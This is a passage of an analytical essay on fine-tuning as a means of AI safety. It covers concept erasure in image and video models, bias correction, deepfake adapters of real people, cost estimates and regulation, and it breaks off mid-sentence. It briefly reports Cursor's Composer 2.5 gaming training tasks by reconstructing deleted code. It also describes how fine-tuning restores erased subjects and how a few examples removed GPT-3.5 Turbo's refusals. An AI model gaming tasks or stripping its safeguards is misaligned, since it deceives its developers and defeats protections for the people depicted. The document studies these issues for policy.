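Removing French horns from the model made it much worse at drawing petrol pumps, parachutes and the other objects. When churches were removed, the model sometimes still drew the buildings but left out the crosses. Ohm's warning about side effects therefore applies to image models too. The side effects are easier to measure in these models than in a chatbot, because a developer can generate thousands of pictures of ordinary objects and have a classifier count the failures.

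Erased Stable Diffusion trains the model to avoid something without specifying what it should draw instead. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed giving the model a replacement, or "anchor", so that a request for a Van Gogh might produce an ordinary painting. Google DeepMind's experiments on Gemini also support using replacements for text, since replacing bad examples worked much better than deleting them.

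### Erased subjects that return

Later training can restore an erased subject, much as it can weaken a chatbot's refusals. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion. In one task they erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. With one method, Erased Stable Diffusion, a face classifier recognised the erased celebrities in 14% of pictures before fine-tuning and 95% after.

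Those later pictures did not include the erased people, but they were still celebrity portraits, so the result is weaker evidence about training on other subjects, such as landscapes. The situation is common, though, and a firm that fine-tunes a model to make better portraits could bring back faces that the original developer had removed.

With one method, unified concept editing, the recognition rate hardly changed, from 0.1% before further training to 0.4% after. This method calculates a change to the weights that connect words to pictures and applies it directly, instead of training the model in small steps. It can make the model treat a celebrity's name as "a person", for example, but it is much less useful for a subject that no single word describes. When the researchers used it on violence, hate, harassment and self-harm, 65% of the pictures from a set of risky prompts were still unsafe.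 The figure after further training was 67%, so the method's effect lasted but was small from the start.

The erased subject sometimes reappeared when the prompt did not mention it. After further training, a model that had lost the ability to draw cars drew one when asked for an aeroplane. A tester who used only the erased names as prompts would have missed this.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also studied a simplified model mathematically. If training on the new pictures moves the weights in directions that overlap at all with those of the erased subject, some of the subject will return. They show that the pull back towards it is at least

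$$2\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_k)\,\gamma}$$

where $1-\bar\alpha_k$ is the share of noise in the unfinished picture and γ measures the overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Because of the square root, an overlap of 0.01 guarantees a tenth of the pull that complete overlap would guarantee, not a hundredth. Real image models are far more complicated, but this helps to explain why training on apparently harmless pictures can have such a large effect.

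Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Erased but Recoverable* that ordinary ways of personalising an image model, such as teaching it a new subject from a few photographs, still weaken or reverse the effects of existing erasure methods. They found that some attention heads barely change during fine-tuning, and that later training of an erased model tends to bring these stable heads back towards their original behaviour. They therefore made the erasure outside these heads, which they say held up better.

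Erasure methods vary widely in how well they withstand deliberate retraining on the erased style. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compared six methods of erasing Van Gogh's style. After brief training on pictures in that style, one method kept most of its effect and the other five lost most or all of theirs. If a court ordered two companies to erase an artist's style from their open-weight models, both could comply in good faith and have very different results a month later. Li and colleagues want developers to measure how well an erasure persists, as well as its initial strength and side effects, which seems a sensible minimum.

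### Training on preferred pictures

Developers also fine-tune image models for goals that are hard to specify, such as good composition or hands with five fingers. People look at two pictures made from the same prompt and choose the better one. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model on these pairs, as it does for text.

A diffusion model builds a picture in many steps, so its exact probability is hard to calculate. The training uses the error in the model's noise estimate as a substitute, because a model usually makes smaller errors on pictures that it is more likely to produce. Write *d*(*x*) for the model's error on picture *x* minus the error of a frozen copy from before training. With *x_c* for the chosen picture and *x_r* for the rejected one, the loss is

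$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[d(x_r) - d(x_c)\right]\right)$$

At the start, both differences are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If the error on the chosen picture then falls from 0.20 to 0.18 and the error on the rejected one rises from 0.20 to 0.21, the bracket is 0.03. With a β of 100, the loss falls to about 0.05.

A model trained on raters' choices picks up their tastes. If they tend to choose pictures of young, slim people in flattering light, the model will probably draw more of them, even when the prompt asks only for "a nurse". OpenAI had a similar problem when it trained ChatGPT on thumbs-up ratings, which favoured flattery. A developer who wants the model to show a wider range of people has to ask for that separately.

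### Balancing the people in the pictures

Ohm thinks bias in generative models might be easier to correct through fine-tuning than through pretraining. One of his main sources, *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023), found that small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct most of the bias a model had picked up in pretraining. But every experiment in that paper used ResNet50, which classifies images and cannot generate them.

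Researchers fine-tuned a classifier on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise bags under the eyes. Women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and the model learned to use sex as a clue. Its false-alarm rates for men and women differed by 46 percentage points. The researchers then changed the mix of training photographs and kept the test the same.

| Women's share of training faces with eye bags | Gap in false alarms | Accuracy score (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) |
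|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46 points | 0.88 |
| 30% | 27 points | 0.88 |
| 40% | 5 points | 0.85 |

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a classifier to recognise household objects from many countries. Raising the share of geographically varied pictures in the 128-picture fine-tuning set from 10% to 20% increased its accuracy from 8.4% to 21.7%. A model pretrained on more varied pictures but fine-tuned on the original mix scored 13.1%.

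Anyone can check one photograph to see whether a classifier has wrongly detected eye bags, but an image generator's bias shows only across a large set of pictures. One picture of a male doctor isn't wrong in itself. The bias shows when 95 of 100 pictures of "a doctor" are of men. Fine-tuning to correct this bias therefore requires evaluating many pictures together. A developer could generate 100 pictures of doctors, use a classifier to estimate how many show women, and reward the model as the share approaches a chosen target.

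Someone has to choose that target, and it cannot suit every prompt. Equal numbers of men and women might be reasonable for "a doctor" but would be wrong for the signers of the American Declaration of Independence, who were all men. Wang and Russakovsky expect other biases, such as stereotyped depictions of people, to carry over from pretraining differently than the two kinds they tested. Critics of image generators mostly complain about stereotypes, so Ohm's source supports his general idea but not his conclusion about generative models.

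### Video models

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *CleanVideo* that an unwanted subject in a video takes shape gradually as the model removes noise, and occupies different parts of different frames. A fixed change can miss the subject, or make the rest of the scene blur and jitter. Another drawback of fine-tuning is that the changed weights affect every prompt. A model trained to avoid nudity might come to associate it with beaches and spoil an innocent beach scene.

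CleanVideo leaves the original weights frozen and adds small trained modules that can change the picture, for example from a naked person to a clothed one. Three scores between 0 and 1 control how strongly a module acts. They depend on the content forming in the picture, how far generation has progressed, and the content of the prompt. The system multiplies the three, so one low score is enough to keep the module's effect weak. A prompt about a woman on a beach might score 0.9 for the text and 0.9 for the timing, but if the picture contains no nudity and scores 0.05, the product is about 0.04 and the module does almost nothing.

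Liao and colleagues report that CleanVideo outperformed earlier methods on three video models. Those methods include *T2VUnlearning* (2025), which fine-tunes the model to erase nudity, celebrities' faces or objects. However, CleanVideo works only while the modules are attached, and anyone who downloads the model can leave them out. Ohm raises the same objection to filters.

Other researchers have also left the model's weights unchanged. *VideoEraser* (2025) requires no training, and *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) describes a system that selects the best layers of the model to act on for each subject. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *EraseAnything++* that methods developed for older image models often fail on newer image and video models, which have a different internal design.

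Erasure seems to last longer when it changes the model's weights. Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) found in *PROBE* that every video erasure method they tested left some ability to produce the erased subject, but fine-tuning left less than methods that act on the prompt or on the model's internal activity. They also found that a subject could be absent from the early frames and reappear later in the clip, so testers have to watch the whole video.

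Chau needs fine-tuning to work for video as well as text and pictures. On the evidence so far, a developer must choose between a more lasting change that may harm other scenes and a more precise one that is easy to remove.

### How much of the chatbot evidence applies

Three findings about language models clearly apply to image models too: a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's output substantially, the change spreads to related subjects, and later training can undo it. The experiments on character are harder to apply. Anthropic taught Claude to reason about ethical dilemmas, and OpenAI rewarded honesty and caution in conversation, but an image model does not give advice or explain its decisions. Emergent misalignment has no obvious equivalent either. To look for one, researchers would have to test whether training an image model on one kind of bad picture makes its other pictures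 worse in unrelated ways.

Many people ask for pictures through a chatbot, which can refuse the request before it reaches the image model. The evidence on refusals, including over-refusal, applies directly in that case, but not when someone runs the image model without the chatbot.

### Adapters of real people

Fine-tuning is cheap, even for people who want pictures that the original developer tried to prevent. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted fine-tuned image models on the sharing site Civitai. By December 2024, users had uploaded 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", almost all of them made to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. People had downloaded these models about 14.9 million times, and 80% of the models were tagged as LoRA adapters.

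The researchers also checked by hand the names and descriptions of 15,349 fine-tuned models on Civitai and Hugging Face. They found 2,083 that depicted real people, of whom 96% were women. They found no mention of the person's consent for any model they examined. Some of the people were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many models had tags or descriptions that hinted at sexual use, though Civitai forbids sexual pictures of real people on the site itself.

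Nobody knows how many images came from these downloads, since one person might never use an adapter and another might make thousands of images with it. The count also leaves out adapters shared privately, so it may be a poor guide to the total harm. But it is good evidence that making an adapter of a real person has become easy. Training one takes a few dozen photographs and a consumer computer.

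This result is awkward for Ohm and Chau because the last person to fine-tune a model is often an anonymous hobbyist, whom a rule aimed at fine-tuning would have to reach. The sharing site may be easier to reach. Just 2,804 users had uploaded all of Civitai's celebrity models, and one of them had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites could ban frequent offenders and require proof of consent. They found no photorealistic models of children, which Civitai already banned, so a site can apparently enforce such a rule when it tries.

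### Training data, erasure and filters compared

Developers and researchers have tried three ways to stop Stable Diffusion from generating sexual images. The first public version came with a filter that censored explicit images, but users could switch it off because the code was public. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training set and pretrained the model again. Gandikota and colleagues instead erased nudity from version 1.4 by fine-tuning it.

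Each model was given the same 4,703 prompts, and a detector counted the pictures with exposed body parts. The original version 1.4 produced 796. Version 2.0, trained on filtered data, produced 417, or roughly half as many, and the erased model, made by fine-tuning, produced 134, or 83% fewer than the original.

This result seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering hazardous biology out of the training text worked better than fine-tuning, but the two studies used different tests. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with further training, while Gandikota and colleagues only gave theirs prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning might well have removed the erased model's advantage. Version 2.0 also differed from version 1.4 in more than its training pictures, and its data filter evidently missed a good deal. Some users complained that the filtering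 had made the generated pictures worse, the kind of side effect Ohm expects from changes to pretraining.

Removing all explicit pictures from the training data would protect an open-weight image model less than removing all dangerous virology would protect a language model. Explicit pictures are much easier to find, and anyone with the weights could train the model on them. For a company that keeps its weights private, an output filter is probably the most useful addition to fine-tuning. It checks the finished picture, so it can catch nudity that the user never mentioned in the prompt, and customers cannot remove it.

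Likenesses are harder to control. A developer can erase a celebrity's likeness from a model, or delete her photographs from the training set. Neither helps a woman who was never in the training set, because an adapter trained on her photographs supplies her face. The model contributes only its general ability to draw realistic people, which no developer would want to erase. An output filter that works from a list of faces has a similar problem, since most people will not be on the list. A hosted service can protect them better by blocking realistic sexual pictures of anyone, which does not require identifying the person.

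## What fine-tuning costs developers compared with the alternatives

Anyone with a good home computer can train an adapter, and the prices Ohm and Chau quote for fine-tuning language models are also very low. Those prices are realistic for a small training run but cover only the computing. A company that wants to change how its chatbot behaves also has to pay for examples, failed attempts and testing, and it has to pay for much of that again when it moves to a new model.

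### The low prices

Ohm uses OpenAI's January 2024 price for fine-tuning GPT-3.5, which was $0.008 per thousand tokens. At 100 tokens per sentence, fine-tuning on 10,000 sentences, or a million tokens, cost $8. Chau's figure of $8 per million tokens in From the New World is the same OpenAI price, so it does not add to Ohm's evidence. Chau also cites Rozado's total of less than $300 and an experiment that fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, for three cents per million tokens.

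*Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) puts the computing cost of turning a GPT-3.5 model into a right-leaning chatbot at $300. That figure excludes preparing the examples. Rozado curated 354 answers to questions from political tests and 224 longer answers by hand, then used a language model to reword the questions and enlarge the dataset. If each of the 578 answers took 15 minutes at $40 an hour, the labour would have cost about $5,800, nearly 20 times as much as the computing.

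### Computing for one training run

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses it to compare budgets for different kinds of training. Running the model takes two of the six operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes the other four. For a model with *N* weights trained on *T* tokens, the total is

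$$C \approx 6NT$$

The table applies the rule to a model with 8 billion weights.

| Training | Tokens | Operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | $1.6 million |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 11 cents |

The dollar figures use a formula from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The formula divides the number of operations by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplies by the hourly rent. The table assumes Nvidia H800 chips running at 25% of their maximum speed and renting for $2 an hour, both within the ranges Denain and Wu use.

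In this example, pretraining takes 15 million times as much computation as fine-tuning. Chau's figure of three cents is also plausible, since adapters need fewer operations and some chips are cheaper to rent. Training a model of this size on the 85 million tokens in Anthropic's largest set of ethical examples would cost only about $9.

Reinforcement learning takes more computing because the model has to write its own answers and attempts each task many times. Generating each token takes two operations per weight, comparing it with the frozen copy takes another two, and training on it takes about six. If the model makes 64 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, the run takes 6.4 billion tokens and about 5 × 10²⁰ operations. Chips run less efficiently while a model is generating text. At 10% of their maximum speed, the run would cost about $2,900, which is about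 27,000 times the cost of the supervised run but less than 0.2% of the cost of pretraining.

Prices also depend on who runs the computers. *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis*, from FinLoRA, a project that fine-tunes models for finance, puts the cost of training an adapter on four rented chips at about $15. Comparable runs cost $162 on Google's fine-tuning service and $312 on OpenAI's, although these services trained different models.

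At the end of 2024, fine-tuning could still be a tiny part of the cost of developing a leading model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip hours to train its V3 model, of which 5,000 went to "post-training". At the report's assumed rent of $2 an hour, that was about $10,000 out of $5.6 million. However, DeepSeek also taught V3 to reason by imitating its R1 models, and the 5,000 hours presumably exclude the time spent training those models.

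### Examples, experiments and tests

Ohm says fine-tuning can cost anything from a trivial sum to an amount that rivals the cost of pretraining, and he does not present $8 as a typical total. He notes that OpenAI spent millions of dollars and many months fine-tuning GPT-4 to avoid dangerous or offensive answers. The expense comes largely from skilled labour. A company that wants a model to handle questions about biological weapons or election fraud safely needs experts to write or judge the answers, and Ohm expects such data will often cost more than the much larger pretraining datasets.

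Even ordinary labour can make fine-tuning expensive. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts for its 2022 fine-tuning method. If each prompt took five minutes, the work would have taken 2,750 hours and cost $110,000 at $40 an hour. Developers now save much of this labour by using language models to write and score many examples, but someone still has to write the standard and check that the model applies it properly, as Anthropic found when its preference model selected poor examples.

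Developers also pay for training runs that never become products. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only 9.6% of that went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The rest included spending on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

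These percentages are rough. Without its video models, for instance, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. The percentages also combine pretraining and fine-tuning, so they don't show how much experimenting fine-tuning requires. If the final run made up a tenth of the spending on computing for fine-tuning, a final run that cost $1,000 would come with another $9,000 of computing. Rozado's $300 includes trial runs, but Ohm's $8 does not.

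Testing can easily cost more than training. Suppose a company needs to ask a model 300,000 questions to check 1,000 subjects for rare side effects, and the model writes 500 tokens for each. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which describes a model from the maker of the programming tool Cursor, lists a price of $2.50 per million tokens. At that price, the answers would cost $375, about 47 times Ohm's $8. If people then spent three minutes on one answer in every 100, they would need another 150 hours.

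The company has to repeat much of this work for each new model. An adapter works only with the model the company trained it on, and a fine-tuned version of a hosted model becomes unavailable when the provider retires the original. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a shutdown date of 11 December 2026 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, 16 months after its release. The company can reuse its examples on the replacement, but it has to train and test again, and the new model may have different faults.

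### The growth of reinforcement learning

The low prices are also for an older, smaller-scale kind of fine-tuning. When OpenAI developed o1 and o3, its early reasoning models, reinforcement learning was a small fraction of total training cost, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Reinforcement learning has since become one of the industry's largest uses of computing.

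In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing that went to "post-training" and reinforcement learning rose from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%. The companies may still do as much pretraining as before. If their total computing grew tenfold, 7% of the new total would be slightly more than 67% of the old one.

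Fine-tuning can take more computing than pretraining, although it is commonly assumed to take much less. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the pretrained model behind Composer 1, and that this later training used more computing than pretraining the base model had. Cursor published only the comparison, not the amounts, so the base model may have taken relatively little computing to pretrain.

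Reinforcement learning has become expensive partly because the tasks take longer. Lambert shows Microsoft AI's figures for a million attempts made in one day of training. The median attempt took 2 minutes for instruction following, 51 minutes for web research and 93 minutes for software engineering. Many tasks also need a second language model to grade the result.

Developers also pay for the tasks a model trains on. Barber and Denain heard from 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI article, and most prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task. A simple copy of a website for a model to practise in costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. A company that wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much. They also cite an estimate from Mechanize that the computing to train on one task costs about $2,400. At that rate, buying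 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each and training on them would cost about $3.4 million.

It is unclear how much longer this growth can continue. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord calculates that a developer needs about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the same improvement it would get by letting a model use 100 times as much computing when it answers. Ord argues that the recent increases were possible only because they started from a very low base, and that further increases of this size will soon be impractical.

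Epoch AI replies that Ord's main evidence is an OpenAI chart with no numbers on its computing axis, and that better methods have probably improved the returns since. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also supports further growth. Its experiment with small models found that pretraining was the better use of extra computing when the budget was small, but that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the budget grows.

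### Paying for abilities and paying for behaviour

Most of this money seems to go towards teaching models abilities. Barber and Denain describe tasks that teach models to fix code, find figures in financial software or fill in spreadsheets. They note that people in the industry tend to treat the older kind of reinforcement learning, in which people or written principles guide a model's behaviour, as separate.

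Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet as an example of what reinforcement learning can add without better pretraining. According to figures he released in December 2026, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the three models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities.

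Composer 1.5 is therefore not proof that teaching a chatbot good manners costs more than pretraining. Conversations are also much shorter than programming tasks, so training on them should use less computing per attempt. But a developer who uses reinforcement learning to teach an agent not to cheat halfway through a software project may have to pay for the whole project on each attempt.

Developers often train abilities and behaviour together, which makes the costs hard to separate. Cursor wanted Composer 2.5 to program better, but also to communicate more clearly and put a sensible amount of effort into each task. When the model made a mistake during a long attempt, the software inserted a hint at that point, such as a list of available tools. The hint made the right choice more likely, and training then moved the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the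 hint. The extra computing should be modest, because the correction applies to a single turn in an attempt that Cursor was running anyway.

Training a model to improve its abilities can also create bad behaviour that costs money to correct. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor found that the model was solving tasks by reconstructing deleted code from leftover files, and Cursor needed monitoring tools to catch this.

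In OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits, data on those traits made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, which gives a rough idea of what training behaviour might cost as part of a larger run. If that data used a proportional share of the computing, it would account for $50,000 of a $1 million run and $5 million of a $100 million run. Nobody has shown that the more expensive run would need the same percentage, so the $5 million figure could be too high.

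### Data filtering, prompts and filters

The cost of filtering the training data depends mostly on whether the developer decides to do it before or after pretraining. Suppose a developer is about to pretrain the model with 8 billion weights and wants a small classifier with 100 million weights to read all 15 trillion tokens first. At two operations per weight per token, the classifier would take 3 × 10²¹ operations and cost about $7,000, or 0.4% of the cost of pretraining. If the developer decides to filter only after pretraining, using the same classifier also means pretraining the model again, for another $1.6 million.

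Testing a filter is also expensive, because the developer has to train a model on the filtered text to see what the model fails to learn. By the same formula, training each of the 6.9-billion-weight *Deep Ignorance* models on 550 billion tokens would cost about $51,000. A developer could test many versions of a small fine-tuning dataset for the same money.

A system prompt costs almost nothing to write, but the service has to process it with every request. Cursor charges $0.50 per million tokens of input for Composer 2.5, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens would cost $500 per million requests. If fine-tuning could replace that prompt for $10,000, it would pay for itself after 20 million requests. Many providers charge less for repeated text, and at those lower rates it would take many more requests to break even.

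| Method | Setting it up | Keeping it in use | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter before a planned pretraining run | About $7,000 of computing, plus tests | Nothing extra per request | Calculated with Denain and Wu's formula |
| Data filter after pretraining | About $1.6 million to pretrain again, plus the filter and tests | Nothing extra per request | The same |
| System prompt of 1,000 tokens | Staff time to write and test it | $500 per million requests | Price from Cursor |
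| Blocked name | A few lines of code | Almost nothing | OpenAI's blocks on names, with no published price |
| Classifier filter | Several weeks of staff work in one case | About 1% more computing | Anthropic's accounts of its classifiers |
| Small adapter | About $15 of computing, plus examples and tests | A new run for each new base model | FinLoRA |

The 1% cost of a classifier filter is a good result from a company that worked hard to reduce it. Other kinds of supervision cost more. According to Lambert, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models' written reasoning added about 20% to the computing needed to run them. A start-up with few users may not mind a high percentage of a small bill, but it would still have to pay staff to build a filter. It could avoid most of that cost by using a ready-made one.

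### OpenAI's withdrawal of customer fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service behind Ohm's $8 figure. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model Ohm and Chau based their prices on.

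OpenAI gave no reason in its notice. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, one customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. It might also have wanted to avoid the safety problems that customers can cause by fine-tuning, but it has not said so in the thread either.

Outsiders can still write prompts for OpenAI's models, put filters around those models, and fine-tune open-weight ones. Fine-tuning open-weight models is good enough for serious commercial products. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot. But Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing, so even a company that succeeds by modifying someone else's model may eventually want to control pretraining.

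The withdrawal bears out Ohm's warning that companies which pretrain models decide who can fine-tune them. When OpenAI retires a base model, a small firm that relied on a fine-tuned version will have to go back to prompting or move to another provider or an open-weight model. Moving could cost far more than $8, since the firm would have to train and test the new model and perhaps pay engineers to run it.

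### Where the cost claim holds

Fine-tuning is cheap for a firm that already has access to a suitable model and wants a change of tone, format or political slant that it can teach with a few hundred examples. If the firm can write and check those examples itself, the total cost is probably a few thousand dollars. A system prompt would be even cheaper for a firm with few users, if the model follows it reliably enough.

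Ohm's argument depends on fine-tuning costing less than pretraining again, even with expert data. This is almost certainly true for large models, because an expert's answer costs the same whatever the size of the model. At $100 per answer, 16,000 answers would cost as much as pretraining the 8-billion-weight model in the earlier example. It would take a million answers to match the cost of a model that took $100 million to pretrain.

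Chau's proposal also requires fine-tuning to be cheaper than the alternatives. For an exact rule about one name, however, a filter is cheaper because a programmer can add the rule in minutes. For hazardous knowledge, if a developer is about to pretrain a model anyway, filtering the training text could cost less than paying experts to write refusals, and would be harder to undo. Fine-tuning is most likely to be the cheapest effective method when the goal requires judgement in many different conversations.

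## Whether regulators gain by aiming rules at fine-tuning

From the New World argues that regulators as well as developers would save, because a single point of control would stop agencies from duplicating work across the supply chain. Regulators' savings would depend on how many firms they have to supervise, and many more firms fine-tune models than pretrain them.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) puts the number of developers who modify someone else's model in the thousands. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. The EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If each of those 18,000 organisations needed a 40-hour review, 36 people working 1,600 hours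 a year would take more than twelve years. In about six months, the same staff could spend 1,000 hours on each of 30 companies that pretrain models. Many of Microsoft's customers probably never fine-tuned anything, and a regulator could inspect a sample, but fine-tuning is still the stage with the most developers to supervise.

Aiming rules at a single point of control, such as fine-tuning, is more likely to reduce the expertise regulators need than the staff time. One team could learn one set of methods and reuse its tests on every model. It would test fine-tuned models, which are closer than base models to what the public will use. A person harmed by a false answer would also know which firm to complain to. These advantages are greatest when one company pretrains, fine-tunes and runs the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. But in that case a rule about the finished product would have the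 same advantages, and nobody would have to decide where fine-tuning ends.

### Rules about results

The main alternative is to tell a firm the result it must achieve and let it choose the technique. A regulator might require public chatbots to warn users with high blood pressure about ibuprofen in 99% of test conversations. One company might meet this standard by fine-tuning and another with a system prompt. Both know their models better than a legislature does, and the rule would still make sense if a new technique replaced fine-tuning. A detailed rule written around the small training runs of 2023 would already be outdated, because reinforcement learning now uses much of the leading companies' computing.

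Rules about results work poorly when nobody can measure the result or when the first failure could be catastrophic. For weapons, a regulator has better reasons to require particular precautions, though these might include filtering the training data.

Small firms may also prefer instructions about technique. A clinic with no machine learning staff would probably rather follow a list of approved examples and tests than hire a lawyer to interpret "reasonable care". A regulator could publish such a list as one accepted way to meet a standard, without making it compulsory.

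Ohm's argument is useful even to a court that cares only about results. If fine-tuning on a few hundred examples would have stopped a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, the company will struggle to argue that prevention was impractical.

### How existing rules treat fine-tuning

China's 2023 measures on generative AI come closest to naming fine-tuning as a remedy. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. The April 2023 draft gave providers three months to prevent a repeat through further training or similar methods, but the final version dropped the deadline. The measures also regulate the data used in both pretraining and later training, so they do not rely on controlling a single stage.

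The EU uses fine-tuning mainly to decide who is responsible for a model. Its AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies the model becomes a provider too. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes a significant change if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most serious large-scale dangers, and a third of 10²³ for others.

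Very little fine-tuning comes near this threshold. The model with 8 billion weights in the earlier example took 7.2 × 10²³ operations to pretrain, so a modifier would need more than 2.4 × 10²³. Supervised fine-tuning on a million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁶, about one five-millionth of that. Training on the ten examples that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals would also fall far short. Cursor's Composer 1.5 used more computing in its later training than in pretraining, so it would cross the threshold if its base model came from another company.

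The one-third test is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most techniques for improving finished models raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. When these techniques involved fine-tuning, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge describes institutions that quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities by fine-tuning it, even on fairly small datasets. The test does spare thousands of small firms from a provider's duties, and firms can calculate whether they meet it. Those that do have duties only for their modification, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

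The original provider cannot use fine-tuning to divide its responsibilities in this way. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model remains the same model from the start of its large pretraining run, and everything the provider does to it afterwards is part of the same "lifecycle". Safety fine-tuning can help a provider meet its duties for systemic risk, but the provider cannot use its safeguards to argue that the model falls outside the systemic-risk category. In 2024, Stanford HAI described a similar argument from OpenAI, that its models were not high-risk if providers excluded dangerous uses and took reasonable precautions.

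The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Act as a whole applies at many stages. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) lists requirements for summaries of training data, precautions against serious risks, and labels on AI-generated pictures. Lawmakers have postponed some of the rules for high-risk systems, and the Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

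California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses training compute to decide which companies to regulate. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would therefore cross the threshold. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but the law does not tell them how to fine-tune. Its implementation was still under discussion in September 2026, when two professors from Berkeley and Stanford sent the state recommendations that Stanford HAI published.

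In July 2025, President Trump took a different approach to political slant by ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Suppliers can show compliance with documents such as the system prompt, the model's specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding the weights where practicable. Fine-tuning examples and marking schemes would be better evidence of what a developer intended, but a supplier may be able to satisfy an agency without handing them over.

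None of these governments has adopted Chau's plan. China treats further training as one remedy among several, the EU and California count the computing power it uses, and the American order mainly sets standards for the product an agency is buying.

### How a weak rule can make models less safe

Chau's rule would apply to the last firm to fine-tune a model. When one company pretrains the model and another adapts it, the rule would regulate only the second, and a weak rule of this kind could reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a simple game to show how. *Fine-Tuning Games*, an earlier paper by Kleinberg, Laufer and Heidari, models the same kind of supply chain without a regulator.

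The game has a "generalist", which makes the original model, and a "specialist", which adapts it. They move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms.
2. The firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model and brings it to safety level β₀.
4. The specialist adapts it and raises the level to β₁.
5. The firms share the revenue, which grows with β₁.

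If either firm walks away, both get nothing. In the simplest version, their profits are

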